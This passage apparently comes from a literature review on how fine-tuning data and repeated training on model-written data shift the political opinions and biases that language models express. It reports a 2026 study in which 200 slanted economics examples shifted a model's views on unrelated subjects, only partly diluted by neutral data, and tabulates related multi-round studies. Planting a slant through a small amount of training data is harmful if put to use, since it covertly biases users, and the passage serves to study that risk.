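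*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model on 200 economics examples with a left-wing or right-wing slant also shifted its answers on other subjects. Mixing in 200 neutral examples, such as programming questions, weakened the shift but did not remove it. The left-wing model was still significantly shifted in all ten other subject areas, though by about half as much, while the right-wing model was significantly shifted only on environment and science. The experiment had only one round of fine-tuning, and the neutral examples expressed no views, so it shows only that adding an equal amount of neutral data does not always remove a slant.

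A single arXiv search, limited to papers since January 2025, found no experiment that varies the share of human data over several rounds and measures political opinions. The search did not separately cover mixtures of human and model-written instructions or preference labels, so a study of that kind may exist. None of the multi-round studies described here tested moral judgements.

| Study | Varied the real share | More than one round | Measured the views expressed |
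|---|---|---|---|
| Kovač and colleagues, quality and variety | yes | yes, 20 | no |
| Kovač and colleagues, senators' tweets | no, share not stated | yes, 20 | yes, political lean |
| Taori and Hashimoto, gender labels | yes, 20% and 50% | yes, 16 | no, gender bias in image labels |
| Wyllie and colleagues | yes | yes, up to 40 | no, groups shown in images |
| Proskurina and colleagues | not separately | yes, 5 | no, gender stereotypes |
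| *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* | no, varied whose opinions | no | yes |
| *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* | no, added neutral data | no | yes |
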